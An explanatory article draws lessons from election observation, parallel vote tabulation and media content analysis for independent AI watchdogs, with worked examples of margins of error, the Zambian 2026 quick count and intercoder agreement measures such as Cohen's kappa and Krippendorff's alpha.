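# Lessons from media monitoring and election observation for independent AI watchdogs

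## What do election observers, media monitors and AI watchdogs do?

Election observers watch how a country runs a vote and publish a judgement of it. Media monitors measure how broadcasters, newspapers and, more recently, social media cover politics, mostly during election campaigns. AI watchdogs, a much newer group, are bodies outside an AI developer that check its conduct or its systems and report publicly, whether or not the developer has invited them.

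Election observation has the longest history and the most settled rules. In the 1950s the United Nations sent small missions to territories that were voting on their future status. According to *Election Observation*, part of the ACE Project's online reference work on running elections, the UN's report on a 1956 referendum in British Togoland, in West Africa, was the first to apply the phrase "free and fair" to a vote. The practice spread fastest at the end of the Cold War, when the share of elections worldwide attended by international monitors rose from 30 per cent in 1989 to 46 per cent in 1991. In 2005 a group of 22 organisations adopted common rules, the *Declaration of Principles for International Election Observation*, which 55 organisations now endorse. It defines observation as gathering information systematically, analysing it impartially and drawing conclusions about the character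 of the election. It leaves the final judgement on whether an election was legitimate to the people of the country.

### Who observes an election

International missions consist of foreigners invited by the host government. Europe's leading sender of such missions is the Office for Democratic Institutions and Human Rights (ODIHR), part of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE). According to *Monitoring the Ballot*, it has observed more than 400 elections in thirty years. To stay neutral, ODIHR does not let people observe elections in their own countries. Under its *Election Observation Handbook* (2010), the rule also covers the interpreters and assistants a mission hires locally. They cannot receive accreditation, the official permission to enter polling stations and counting centres as an observer.

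Citizen observers are nonpartisan groups that observe elections in their own country. They rely on the right to take part in public affairs, so in principle they need no invitation, though they still need accreditation. They far outnumber international observers. More than four million people in over 100 countries have served as citizen observers, including half a million volunteers in the Philippines in 1986.

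On election day, international observers move between polling stations, staying about half an hour in each, while a citizen observer typically spends the whole day at one station, from opening to the count. If citizen observers stay through the count at randomly chosen stations and report the figures, their organisation can produce a quick count, an estimate of the national result based on that sample. The margin of error is the range around an estimate within which the true figure probably lies, usually with 95 per cent confidence. For example, an estimate of 52 per cent with a margin of two points gives a range of 50 to 54 per cent. The margin accounts only for chance in the selection of stations, not for a badly chosen sample or misread figures. GNDEM's *Declaration of Global Principles*, the code of the worldwide network of citizen observer groups, therefore asks members to publish details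 of the sample along with the margin of error.

Observers are also divided into long-term and short-term. ODIHR opens an office in the capital six to eight weeks before the vote, with a core team of perhaps ten to fifteen analysts. Long-term observers arrive about a week later. They go out to the regions in pairs, usually of different nationalities, and stay until at least a week after election day. They meet officials, parties, minority leaders and journalists, and report weekly. Short-term observers come for about a week. After a briefing and a day to learn their area, they visit polling stations and fill in a form at each one. A statistician combines the forms overnight for the mission's preliminary statement, and a final report follows about eight weeks after the election process ends.

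ODIHR sometimes sends only long-term observers. It may do this where voters have no real choice between parties, because watching them vote would add nothing. A well-run polling day is weak evidence of a fair election if there were problems earlier.

Party agents also sit in polling stations, where voters could easily mistake them for observers, but they represent a candidate or a party. Under the 2005 declaration, contestants should have access to every stage of the election because they have "vested interests" in it, while observers must have no such interest. Observer missions should welcome information from the parties and assess it independently. The same caution would apply when an AI company tests a rival's model, though this is an inference that appears in none of the election texts. The results may be correct and useful, but they come from a competitor.

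### What media monitors count

Media monitors start by measuring coverage. They choose the main television channels, radio stations and newspapers, usually follow the broadcasters through evening prime time, and log who appears in each item and for how long. The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, prepared the *Guidelines on Media Analysis During Election Observation Missions* (2005) with ODIHR and others. The checklist in the guidelines also covers how long politicians speak directly, the topics, the order of items, and whether each reference is positive, negative or neutral.

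According to ACE Project, the Cambodian citizen group Comfrel found in 2007 that about 93 per cent of political coverage on state-owned media, some 167 hours, dealt with the government's activities, and that the ruling party received about 82 per cent of the airtime that went to parties. A broadcaster would find it harder to dispute such figures than to dispute what they mean.

Tone is harder to measure because someone has to judge it. ACE Project recommends counting a story's sources and recording who they are, to limit the monitor's own bias. Timing and counting cannot show that a report was false or that an editor left out an opposition rally, so monitors also compare outlets with one another and with what the mission's other observers saw at the same event. Some bias affects neither airtime nor tone. The Venice Commission guidelines describe an election in which the logo of the state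 broadcaster's campaign news was almost identical to the ruling party's symbol.

Civil society groups monitored media coverage of elections before the large observation missions did. Namibia Peace Plan 435, a local organisation, monitored coverage of Namibia's 1989 elections, and international groups such as ARTICLE 19, which campaigns for free expression, started projects in Africa. Two developments then led the missions to adopt media monitoring. In 1994 the OSCE's member states told ODIHR to observe before, during and after elections, and to assess whether the media could work freely and independently. Critics were also objecting that the missions focused too much on polling day, which the American scholar Thomas Carothers argued in 1997 led observers to miss violations elsewhere in the process. According to the Venice Commission, media analysis has been part of the observation method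 since 1998, and every mission since then has employed a media analyst. To explain why, the guidelines quote the legal scholar Guy Goodwin-Gill, who said that elections are "not to be judged by what happens on polling day alone".

The analyst who joins a mission trains a team of monitors. According to ACE Project, these are usually nationals of the country, because the work requires knowing the language and understanding local politics. This is a sensible exception to the rule against local observers, but the monitors who code the coverage may well have a stake in the election, so the guidelines require them to follow a code of conduct.

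### Four types of AI watchdog

AI watchdogs focus mostly on frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They have no common declaration like the one election observers adopted in 2005. They can be sorted by what they examine and whose help they need.

Third-party evaluators test models or practices with the developer's cooperation. The nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studies AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, to find out whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists its published evaluations, including a September 2026 test of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, carried out in partnership with the company. Cooperation matters because some of what METR wants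 to examine never becomes public, such as incidents inside a company or the agents that the company's own staff use. However, METR wrote in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that its work relies on strong relationships with companies and that this affected its judgement calls, including which redactions it contested, though it stands by its conclusions. Among election observers, the closest equivalent is an invited mission, although METR does not describe itself that way.

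Other watchdogs test products that anyone can use. In 2023 two European nonprofits, AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics, asked Microsoft's Bing Chat about elections in Switzerland and two German states and checked the answers. Such testers usually have only black-box access, meaning they can send a model inputs and see its outputs but not its internals. Like citizen observers, they need no invitation, and they see the product as its users do. They cannot examine a model that the company has not released, or see why a released one answers as it does.

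A third type scores company documents and promises. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish protocols for evaluating their models for severe risks and limiting those risks. Four more have joined since, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The Midas Project, a watchdog nonprofit, uses its Seoul Commitment Tracker to rate how well the signatories have kept their promises. Its February 2025 press release, reprinted by Journal of Cyber Policy as *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*, credited OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with addressing the misuse of AI for biological weapons and cyberattacks, but reported broken promises across the field.

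Several other groups also assess AI companies. Wang, Huang and colleagues used "publicly disclosed behavior" to score 16 companies on the eight voluntary commitments that companies made to the White House in 2023. Under this method, a company can lose points for a promise it keeps without publicizing it, and may keep points for a policy it publishes but ignores. In this respect the scorers resemble media monitors more than election observers, because they study published material and do not see the conduct behind it. Sometimes the lack of public information is itself a finding. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the graders noted that it remains unclear which body inside Google DeepMind can halt a model's deployment independently of its executives.

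Finally, some bodies collect reports of failures. The AI Incident Database, run by the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative, gathers accounts of harm and near-harm from AI systems in use, many of them from the press. Such a collection can show that a kind of failure happens but not how often, because nobody knows how many cases go unreported. ODIHR's observers complete a form at every polling station they visit, whether or not they find problems, and write separate reports on particular incidents, noting whether they saw the irregularity themselves or heard of it from someone else. Incident databases have no equivalent of the form completed at every station.

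### Judging without the power to compel

An ODIHR observer who sees an official break the rules may point it out, but may not give instructions or reverse a decision. Media monitors on a mission have the same limits. They can publish evidence that a station is biased but, unlike a broadcasting regulator, they cannot discipline it. No AI watchdog described here can make a developer open its systems, change a model or keep a promise.

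These groups' influence therefore rests mostly on their credibility. Their findings can prompt people who do hold power to act. During Malawi's first multi-party election, in 1994, the electoral commission took notice of civil society monitoring and used its authority to try to make coverage fairer. Contradictory findings weaken that influence. Zimbabwe's government restricted which observers could attend the elections of 2000 and 2002, and the missions that did go reached conflicting verdicts. The disagreement made the missions less effective and, according to ACE Project, may have worsened tensions in the country.

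The watched party can also benefit from a watchdog's credibility. A government may hope that the presence of observers will make a bad election look respectable, and the 2005 declaration tells organisations to stay away, or to speak out, where that is likely. An AI developer might gain in the same way from inviting in a credible evaluator, though this is an inference from the incentives. If so, the evaluator has some leverage because it can refuse.

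Whether AI watchdogs can use the methods of election observers and media monitors depends on five things. The first is whether the facts can be sampled. Election observers can draw a sample from a country's list of polling stations, but nobody has a list of everything people ask a chatbot. The second is whether different people can code the facts consistently. This is easy for minutes of airtime, harder for tone, and can be harder still for company promises. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a study of twelve developers' policies, found commitments too vague to determine whether the companies had kept them. The third is who grants access. The government under observation decides this for an election, and the developer decides it for an unreleased model. The fourth is who pays. International missions should take no money from the host government, and METR takes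 none from AI companies, though it uses free access to their models. The fifth is who can retaliate against the watchdog. Foreign observers usually go home after a week or two, but citizen observers remain within reach of the police, and outside testers need accounts that the developer can close.

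## How can observers check an election result without counting every vote?

Officials at a polling station count its ballots, announce the result and send it to a tabulation centre, where other officials add up the stations' results. A citizen observer can watch the count, because it takes place in one room on one night, but the adding up is much harder to watch. Observers at the centre would not know if someone changed a result sheet on the way there, and they are unlikely to spot a false entry among the thousands of figures in its computers.

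A quick count estimates the national totals from the official results at a random sample of polling stations, so observers can check how the station results were added up without watching it happen. If the announced totals fall well outside the estimate, somebody altered figures after the station counts or made serious mistakes with them. Exit polls instead rely on interviewers asking people leaving a polling station how they voted. They can be unreliable because some voters feel uncomfortable giving an honest answer, according to the Westminster Foundation for Democracy's *Understanding Parallel Vote Tabulation* (2025).

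### From a full tally to a sample

The first quick count used results from every polling station that volunteers could reach, rather than from a sample. In 1986 Ferdinand Marcos, the president of the Philippines, called an early election, and the National Citizens' Movement for Free Elections (NAMFREL) organised half a million volunteers to collect the results. The election commission tried to declare Marcos the winner with 53.6 per cent, but NAMFREL's tally, which covered most stations, showed that the opposition candidate, Corazon Aquino, had won. More than a dozen of the commission's own computer operators publicly denounced the official figures as rigged. Hundreds of thousands of people came out onto the streets, and Marcos soon left for exile in Hawaii.

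In 1988, Chile voted on whether General Augusto Pinochet should rule for eight more years. A new nonpartisan group, the Committee for Free Elections, sent observers to a representative 10 per cent of the country's 22,247 polling stations. The National Democratic Institute (NDI), an American nonprofit that helped the committee, describes this as the first time citizens used statistical sampling to verify an official result.

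On the night of the vote, the official tabulation stalled with Pinochet's side ahead. The committee's projection, based on a tenth of the polling stations, correctly showed Pinochet losing, as did an exit poll and the opposition's own tally from its poll watchers. On his way to an emergency meeting of the junta, the air force commander told the radio that the No side appeared to have won. The junta then rejected Pinochet's plan to use emergency powers to void the vote, and the official result gave No almost 56 per cent. Because three separate estimates agreed, nobody can say how much the committee's sample alone contributed to this outcome.

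Quick counts have more often confirmed official results than contradicted them. In Bulgaria in 1990, the former communists unexpectedly came first, and opposition supporters gathered in the capital, convinced the government had cheated. The Bulgarian Association for Fair Elections, many of whose leaders disliked the outcome, announced that its sample matched the official figures, and the protesters went home.

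Observers in Montenegro's 2006 independence referendum were the first to report by text message. Most groups now also record how officials run the voting and the count, so NDI has renamed the quick count "process and results verification for transparency", or PRVT. NDI has helped with more than 170 quick counts in over 50 countries.

### Drawing the sample and collecting the results

*Process and Results Verification for Transparency* (Brothers, Brown and colleagues, 2023), NDI's current guide for citizen groups, describes work that begins with the sampling frame, the complete list from which a statistician draws the sample. The frame lists every polling station in the country, with its region and ideally its number of registered voters. A list of voting centres is not enough, because one school may hold several stations that count separately.

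The number of polling stations a group needs to sample depends on the precision it wants and hardly at all on the size of the country. Samples usually run from 500 to 1,500 stations. Observers sampled about 1,500 of Indonesia's roughly 500,000 stations in 2004, and the same number of Nigeria's roughly 120,000 in 2019. A larger sample gives a narrower margin of error, but each additional observer needs training and supervision, and bad data can do more harm than a slightly wider margin. Brothers and colleagues add that a sample has to pass a "laugh test" by being credible to a public that may not believe 1,000 stations can represent 20,000.

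The statistician sorts the list into strata, such as provinces or urban and rural areas, and draws stations at random within each one. *A copula based approach for electoral quick counts* (2019) states the usual rule that a stratum with a tenth of the voters receives a tenth of the sampled stations. Stratifying prevents an unlucky draw from including too many stations in the capital, for example, and it can narrow the margin of error if stations within a stratum have similar results. Strata can also be based on past results. For Venezuela's July 2024 presidential election, Mebane (2024) used results from 2013 to 2021 to sort stations on a seven-point scale, from most favourable to the opposition to most favourable to the government.

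Once the statistician has drawn the sample, the group may not swap a remote station for one that is easier to reach, because people in remote places may vote differently. Observers stay at their station until officials announce the result, and do not handle ballots. Every observer fills in the same form, which records when the station opened, whether it had the necessary materials, whether party agents watched the count and agreed with it, and how many votes each candidate received.

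Most groups now send these answers to a data centre by text message, in stages through the day. Reporting used to take more work. NDI's *Collecting and Analyzing Quick Count/PVT Data*, part of a 2002 handbook, describes observers making three telephone calls for each report, to the data centre, a regional coordinator and a private back-up number. In Malawi in 1999, sixteen vehicles drove circuits to collect the observers' reports.

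Staff at the data centre look for impossible or unusual figures, such as 120 people voting at a station with 100 registered voters, and ring the observer to check. Some groups also ask for a photograph of the official result sheet. If the observer made a typing error, staff correct it. If officials did announce the figure, staff keep it in the data and the group investigates.

### The margin of error when stations are the sample

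The statistician needs a formula that takes account of how the votes reached the sample. Observers do not pick voters at random. They pick polling stations, and every vote in a chosen station comes along with it. Statisticians call this cluster sampling. Neighbours tend to vote alike, so the five-hundredth vote from one station adds much less information than a vote from somewhere else. With the quantities that Brothers and colleagues list, the standard formula for the margin at 95 per cent confidence is:

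margin = 1.96 × √[ (1 − f) × Σ(aᵢ − p·mᵢ)² ÷ (k × (k − 1) × M²) ]

Here k is the number of stations in the sample, aᵢ is the candidate's votes at station i, mᵢ is the total number of valid votes there, M is the average of mᵢ, and p is the candidate's share across the whole sample. The fraction of the country's stations in the sample is f, which is often small enough to ignore. For each station, the formula compares the votes the candidate received with the votes they would have received with share p. Larger differences make the margin wider.

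Take an invented country with 20,000 polling stations of equal size, from which observers report on a random 1,000. Each station counts 500 votes, so the sample holds 500,000. The candidate's share varies between stations with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 20 points. With equal stations the formula shrinks to:

margin = 1.96 × √(1 − f) × s ÷ √k

where s is that standard deviation. Dividing 20 by the square root of 1,000 gives 0.63 points, and multiplying by 1.96 gives 1.24. The sample is a twentieth of all stations, so √(1 − f) is 0.975, and the margin comes to about plus or minus 1.2 points.

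A statistician who treated the 500,000 votes as independent draws would instead calculate a margin of 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 500,000), or 0.14 points. This is almost nine times too narrow, because the 500,000 votes give only as much precision as about 6,250 independent ones. Even with honest officials and a properly drawn sample, the estimate would miss the true figure by more than half a point in about four elections out of ten. A group relying on the 0.14-point margin would wrongly allege fraud each time. Sampling more stations would narrow the margin much more than sampling larger ones, though halving it takes about four times as many stations.

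NDI's *Statistical Principles of a PVT/Quick Count*, another chapter of the 2002 handbook, contains a version of this mistake. For Peru's 2001 presidential election, NDI wanted a margin of 0.32 points at 99 per cent confidence, calculated that this required 163,185 voters, and divided by 160 voters per station to get 1,020 stations. If shares varied by 20 points between stations, the margin would have been about 1.6 points. NDI did note that the true margin would be larger than the one calculated for voters.

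Observers can't know their margin of error in advance, because it depends on how much results vary between polling stations, which they see only as the results arrive. In 2012, Ghanaian observers estimated the leading candidate's share at 51.38 per cent, plus or minus 1.33 points. In Kenya in 2013, where each of the two main candidates tended to win either about 95 per cent or about 5 per cent of a station's votes, the margin of error for the leader's share was 2.68 points.

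### Zambia, August 2026

The Christian Churches Monitoring Group (CCMG), a coalition of Zambian faith-based organisations, has run quick counts at the country's last four presidential elections. In 2021 the official figures fell within CCMG's estimated range, and the defeated president, Edgar Lungu, conceded to Hakainde Hichilema. In August 2026 they fell outside it. CCMG (2026) sampled 1,500 of the country's 13,529 polling stations and received results from 1,491 of them.

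| | CCMG estimate | Range | Official result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turnout | 53.5% | 52.9–54.1% | 57.2% |
| Hichilema (UPND) | 56.0% | 54.3–57.7% | 60.5% |
| Mundubile (NRPUP) | 42.3% | 40.7–44.0% | 37.9% |
| Rejected ballots | 2.8% | 2.6–2.9% | 2.5% |

The sampled stations had about 964,000 registered voters, so they produced roughly half a million votes, as in the invented example. The margin of error was 1.7 points, compared with 1.2 in the example, because results vary more between Zambian stations. The simplified formula implies a standard deviation of roughly 35 points.

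All four gaps in the table are consistent with somebody having added votes for Hichilema's party, the UPND. Extra votes would raise turnout and Hichilema's share, lower the share of his main rival, Brian Mundubile, and dilute the rejected ballots. The nine missing stations cannot account for the gap in Hichilema's share, because the estimate would have risen by less than 0.3 points even if the UPND had won every vote there.

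CCMG traced the excess to 30 of the 226 constituencies, where official turnout was at least ten points above the top of the estimated range. In Solwezi North, the estimate was 46 per cent plus or minus 4, and official turnout was 93 per cent, 43 points above the top of that range. Average turnout rose by 6 points from 2021 in those 30 constituencies and fell by 15 in the others. CCMG sampled only six or seven stations per constituency on average, too few for a dependable margin of error, but the gap in Solwezi North is far too large for sampling error to explain.

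The most direct evidence came from comparing records, without any statistics. Observers obtained the tally-centre records for four constituencies, which list each station's result as the centre entered it. CCMG compared these with the results its monitors had copied down at 24 sampled stations. Thirteen matched exactly. At ten, the tally centre had recorded more UPND votes than the station had announced, 178 more on average, while the other candidates' figures were unchanged. At Fungulwe Primary School, for example, 407 UPND votes became 808. At the remaining station, the tally centre had recorded ten more votes for Mundubile's party.

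In Mongu Central, the totals matched at all nine sampled stations, although official turnout was 90 per cent against an estimate of 56 per cent. The extra votes must have entered the count either at stations outside the sample or when officials added up the constituency's totals. The list of 30 constituencies probably understates how far the practice spread, because it omits Kalomo Central, where two of the five sampled stations had inflated totals.

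CCMG still concluded that Hichilema had won more than half the vote, which makes a second round unnecessary, but warned that the added votes could affect how officials allocate seats in parliament. The European Union's mission had observers at the tabulation in 64 of the 226 constituency centres (EU EOM, 2026). A mission would have struggled to reach them all, but the quick count tested the national total regardless of which centres the changes came from.

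### Missing reports and late lists

The formula assumes that every sampled station reports, or that the few missing ones are a random selection, which they rarely are. In 2002 NDI wrote that groups attempting their first quick count recovered about 75 per cent of their data within three hours, and that the losses were nearly always heaviest in remote areas.

Suppose that half of the 1,000 sampled stations in the invented country are urban and half rural, and that a candidate wins 60 per cent in the towns and 44 per cent in the countryside, or 52 per cent overall. If 450 urban stations report but only 300 rural ones, the estimate is 53.6 per cent. The error of 1.6 points exceeds the margin of 1.2, and the formula gives no sign of it. Doubling the sample would produce the same error with a narrower margin. According to *Dealing with missing data under stratified sampling designs* (2022), no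 quick count in Mexico has received its complete sample in time for the final estimate, due at about ten at night, and larger samples would make the bias worse.

NDI has changed its advice on stations that fail to report. The 2002 handbook recommended adding extra stations, at least half of them rural, and weighting the results so that each stratum counts for its proper share. In the example, weighting would give the right answer, provided that the 200 rural stations that did not report voted like the 300 that did. Brothers and colleagues reject weighting for quick counts because the missing stations may be the most remote or lie in areas of conflict, and the older data needed to adjust for this may come from the same officials whom the public distrusts. They ask for a response from practically every station, and report that groups in more than twenty countries achieved response rates over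 98 per cent between 2015 and 2021. Weighting is better than leaving an imbalance alone, but its assumptions are hardest to defend in the disputed elections where people most want a quick count.

Even when observers lose results from only a few stations, the cause is worth checking. At two stations in Kalomo Central, UPND supporters chased away the CCMG monitors and the party agents before the count. Votes at stations where this happens may well differ from votes elsewhere.

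Late changes to the list of polling stations cause a similar problem earlier on. Electoral commissions often publish the final list only shortly before the vote, so groups may plan with an old list and then revise the sample, which can mean moving observers at the last minute. If officials add stations after groups draw the sample, those stations have no chance of selection, and the sample no longer represents the whole country. Leaving out stations abroad has the same effect, and Brothers and colleagues advise including them where emigrants cast enough votes to affect the outcome.

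### Close races and the decision to publish

In Kenya's 2022 presidential election, the gap between the two leading candidates was smaller than the quick count's margin of error, and both candidates' ranges included the 50 per cent needed to avoid a second round. The Elections Observation Group (ELOG), which ran the count, could say that the official results were consistent with its sample but not who had won. In a two-way race, the margin of error on the lead is about twice that on either candidate's share, because a vote that one candidate loses goes to the other. If the margin on each share is 1.2 points, a result of 51 to 49 is too close to call, because the 2-point lead is smaller than its margin of about 2.4 points.

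This also means that a matching result can't rule out small-scale fraud. In the invented country, dishonest officials could move half a point from one candidate to another without pushing the total outside the range. That wouldn't change the winner in most elections, but it could in a very close race.

A group should not project a result until nearly all the sampled stations have reported and the observers' forms show that voting and counting went reasonably well. Early figures can mislead because the capital usually reports first. In its older method, NDI recalculated the estimate separately for the capital, other towns and the countryside as reports arrived, until the figures stopped changing.

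Deciding when to publish a projection is a political judgement. Publishing before the election commission does discourages tampering and gives the public information while it waits for official results. In Indonesia in 1999, a university forum's quick count supplied the only credible results for several weeks. However, a mistake in an early projection could discredit an honest official count, and the commission may feel that the group is taking over its role. Waiting allows more checks, but critics can then accuse the group of adjusting its figures to fit the official ones, and the declared winner may already be celebrating. As a compromise, Brothers and colleagues suggest announcing that the projection is finished but holding back the numbers.

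### What a quick count can and cannot catch

A quick count detects changes made after the station count, if they are large enough to exceed the margin. It cannot correct for anything that happened earlier, because the estimate starts from the figures station officials announced, which already include any votes stuffed into ballot boxes before the count. Observers at a sampled station may record the stuffing, but the statistician cannot subtract it. If an observer's presence deters stuffing, the sampled stations will also have less of it than the rest, a possibility researchers have tested in field experiments.

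Observers also can't detect intimidation away from the polling station or an unfair campaign from the vote totals. Before Zimbabwe's 2013 election, the Zimbabwe Electoral Support Network judged voter registration and media coverage so skewed that an accurate count would only lend credibility to a bad election. It still sent observers to a random sample of stations to measure how officials ran the voting, but chose not to publish a projection of the result. The observers found that officials had turned away large numbers of urban voters. In Kenya in 2017, the quick count agreed with an official result that the Supreme Court later annulled.

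The method also depends on conditions that an observer group cannot create. The group needs a complete list of polling stations early enough to draw the sample and train observers. The event must have a fixed date and an end, so that every observer measures the same thing on the same day. Officials must also count the votes at each station, in front of observers, and announce the result there. If they move the boxes before opening them, or mix in many absentee ballots, the group has no station figures it can trust. Parliamentary elections are also harder to check because each constituency would need its own sample. With only about 150 stations in a constituency, Brothers and colleagues consider it more accurate to cover them all.

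Public station counts are the most important difference between checking an election and checking an AI developer's claims, although none of the election guides makes this comparison. CCMG could check a national total because it was the sum of station counts that officials had already announced in front of witnesses. When an AI developer publishes an overall figure, such as the percentage of harmful requests that its model refused, outsiders usually cannot see the individual conversations behind it. They can test the model with their own questions, but a different result would not show that the developer had miscalculated.

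## How do media monitors turn news coverage into reliable data?

Media monitors have to produce their own figures, whereas observers in a quick count copy down figures that officials have already announced. Monitors watch hours of television and decide, for example, when a report stops being about the prime minister and whether it was flattering. They use content analysis, which means sorting material into categories under written rules and counting the results. The counts are worth publishing only if someone else, applying the same rules to the same broadcasts, would get much the same numbers.

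The Venice Commission guidelines describe the version of the method that ODIHR and other international missions use. *Monitoring of Media Coverage of Elections* (Kužel, 2020), a Council of Europe toolkit for citizen groups, follows nearly the same steps.

### Choosing the question, the outlets and the hours

Monitors start with a question, such as whether voters could hear from all the main parties. They can't measure pluralism directly, so they choose indicators, usually the time each party received and how favourably the outlet portrayed it. *Media content monitoring* (2020), a guide from the Dutch press-freedom organisation Free Press Unlimited, advises monitors to settle the purpose first so that they don't collect more data than they will use.

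Analysts first select state and public broadcasters, because taxpayers fund them and they have a stronger duty to be fair. They then add the main private channels and national newspapers. The Venice Commission also suggests including newspapers with small print runs that politicians and other journalists read. In countries where the state dominates the media, Kužel includes independent papers and websites with few readers, because these outlets give space to other views.

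Monitors normally record from six in the evening until midnight and code every type of programme, not only the news. Albania's electoral code for 2001, for example, barred candidates from presenting programmes, and a monitor who watched only news bulletins could have missed a breach.

Money limits how much a team can cover. The Venice Commission would rather follow fewer outlets for longer than ten for only the last week of a two-month campaign. Kužel recommends at least two weeks of data before judging whether an outlet is balanced, since one big event can distort the results from a shorter period.

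Unlike in a quick count, the analyst chooses the sample of outlets by judgement, so the results have no margin of error and cannot be used to estimate what other outlets did. A finding that three channels favoured the government applies only to those three channels in the hours monitored. Even this kind of sampling is difficult on social media, because there is no prime time or front page, and two users of the same service may see entirely different posts.

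### Dividing up a broadcast

Monitors code coverage in units of context, such as a single news item or talk show. Within each one, they make a separate record for every recording unit, which is a stretch devoted to one politician or party.

Take an invented news item. The presenter spends 30 seconds describing how Smith, the health minister, opened a long-awaited hospital. Smith then speaks for 25 seconds and uses 10 of them to attack Jones, an opposition candidate. A monitor could enter three records:

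| Subject | Affiliation | Time | Direct speech | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith, described by the presenter | Government | 30 s | 0 s | Positive |
| Smith, speaking | Government | 25 s | 25 s | Neutral |
| Jones, mentioned by Smith | Opposition | 10 s | 0 s | Negative |

Direct speech is the time in which viewers hear the politician's own words. Under Kužel's rules, the 10 seconds in which Smith talks about Jones count twice, as Smith's speaking time and as indirect coverage of Jones. Monitors record seconds because counting appearances can mislead. Jones, for example, has one of the three records here but only 15 per cent of the time. For newspapers, monitors measure the area of coverage in square centimetres.

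### Writing the codebook

Each entry in that table depends on a decision another monitor could have made differently. The codebook, the manual of definitions and rules that all coders follow, should settle these decisions in advance.

One such decision is whether Smith's airtime belongs to the government or to Smith's party. Two coders who decide this differently will report different shares of coverage for the ruling party from the same broadcast. The Venice Commission leaves the choice to the analyst, but wants separate figures for the government so that readers can see any advantage from being in office. When a president or minister is seeking re-election, Kužel records their coverage as an official separately from their coverage as a candidate.

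Tone needs the most careful rules. Most teams use the three scores in the table, and some use a five-point scale. Monitors consider what the journalist said about the politician, whether the story was good or bad news for the politician, and the choice of words and pictures. A station might say that the president "stated" something but that an opponent "alleged" it, or film one party's rallies from angles that make the crowds look bigger. Kužel tells monitors to ask what impression an average voter would get, not how a party's supporters would see the item. By that test, the coverage of Jones is negative even though the presenter expressed no opinion.

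MEMO 98, a Slovak monitoring organisation, gives its coders examples of how to classify reports. A report that a minister's speeding car injured a pedestrian is negative for the minister, and a report that a politician attended a session of parliament is neutral.

A fair report of a corruption trial will be bad news for the defendant, so a negative score does not mean that the outlet did anything wrong. Monitors look for a lasting difference in how an outlet treats comparable politicians. They also weight tone by time and publish the minutes behind each percentage, because a finding that 70 per cent of a party's coverage was negative means very little if the party received five seconds in total.

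### Training and checking the coders

The Venice Commission allows about a week for training. Monitors spend three days learning the purpose and the rules, and then code for about four days while the analyst checks their work.

The analyst can test monitors' consistency in three ways. A monitor can code the same recording twice, some days apart, to show whether their judgements are stable. Two monitors can code the same recording separately, which researchers call double coding. The analyst can also compare a monitor's coding with a reference version that experts have already coded. This last test can catch errors that double coding misses, because two monitors who misunderstood a rule in the same way will agree with each other.

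When monitors disagree about tone during the project, Kužel has the team or its leader discuss the item and decide. He argues that the few differences left are between neighbouring scores and affect only seconds of coverage. Discussion probably improves the final data, but it also removes the evidence of how often monitors disagreed. To measure agreement, a team has to keep the scores each monitor gave before the discussion.

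Software prevents some simpler mistakes. A spreadsheet can reject any tone score other than −1, 0 or 1, and warn the person entering data if a politician's direct speech is longer than their total airtime. The team also archives the recordings so it can check an entry months later.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of items that both coders put in the same category:

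percent agreement = items coded the same ÷ items coded by both × 100

Suppose two coders decide whether each of 100 invented news items is negative about the government:

| | B: negative | B: not negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: negative** | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| **A: not negative** | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| **Total** | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The two coders agree on 90 items, but someone who marked every item "not negative" without watching any of them would also agree with either coder on 90.

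Cohen's kappa corrects for this by removing the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) ÷ (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed agreement, here 0.90. Pₑ is the agreement expected if both coders assigned labels at random, in the proportions they actually used. They would both choose "negative" for 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01 of the items and both choose "not negative" for 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81. Pₑ is therefore 0.82, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance, which is what the person who watched nothing would score.

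The low score reflects a real problem, because the coders agreed on only five of the 15 items that at least one of them called negative. The disagreement doesn't show in their totals, since each coder would report that 10 per cent of the coverage was negative. It would matter more if the analyst used the negative items to work out which minister or programme attracted the criticism.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

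α = 1 − Dₒ ÷ Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement, here 0.10. Dₑ, the expected disagreement, is the chance that two labels drawn at random from all 200 differ. Since 20 are "negative" and 180 are not, that chance is 2 × (20 ÷ 200) × (180 ÷ 199), or 0.181. Alpha is then 1 − 0.10 ÷ 0.181, or 0.45, almost the same as kappa. Alpha is more flexible than kappa because it works with any number of coders, even if some of them missed items, and can treat a split between positive and negative as worse than one between neutral and negative. Either coefficient also works if one of the coders is an AI judge, a language model used to score an AI system's outputs.

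### How much agreement is enough?

Klaus Krippendorff, who devised alpha, advises researchers to rely on data that score at least 0.80, to draw only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.80, and to discard anything lower. In 1977 the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch proposed more lenient labels, calling 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". The 0.44 in the example is therefore moderate by their scale, but Krippendorff would discard the data. Landis and Koch admitted that their boundaries were arbitrary, and no formula can determine how much error is acceptable for a particular conclusion. Coders who agree only moderately may still detect a channel that is hostile to one party every night, but not a difference of two or three points between channels.

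Researchers also dispute the coefficients themselves. If half of the 100 items had been negative and the coders had still split on ten, kappa would have been 0.80 instead of 0.44. Critics see this as a flaw, since the coders disagreed just as often. Supporters reply that when negative items are rare, 90 per cent agreement is weak evidence that coders can recognise one.

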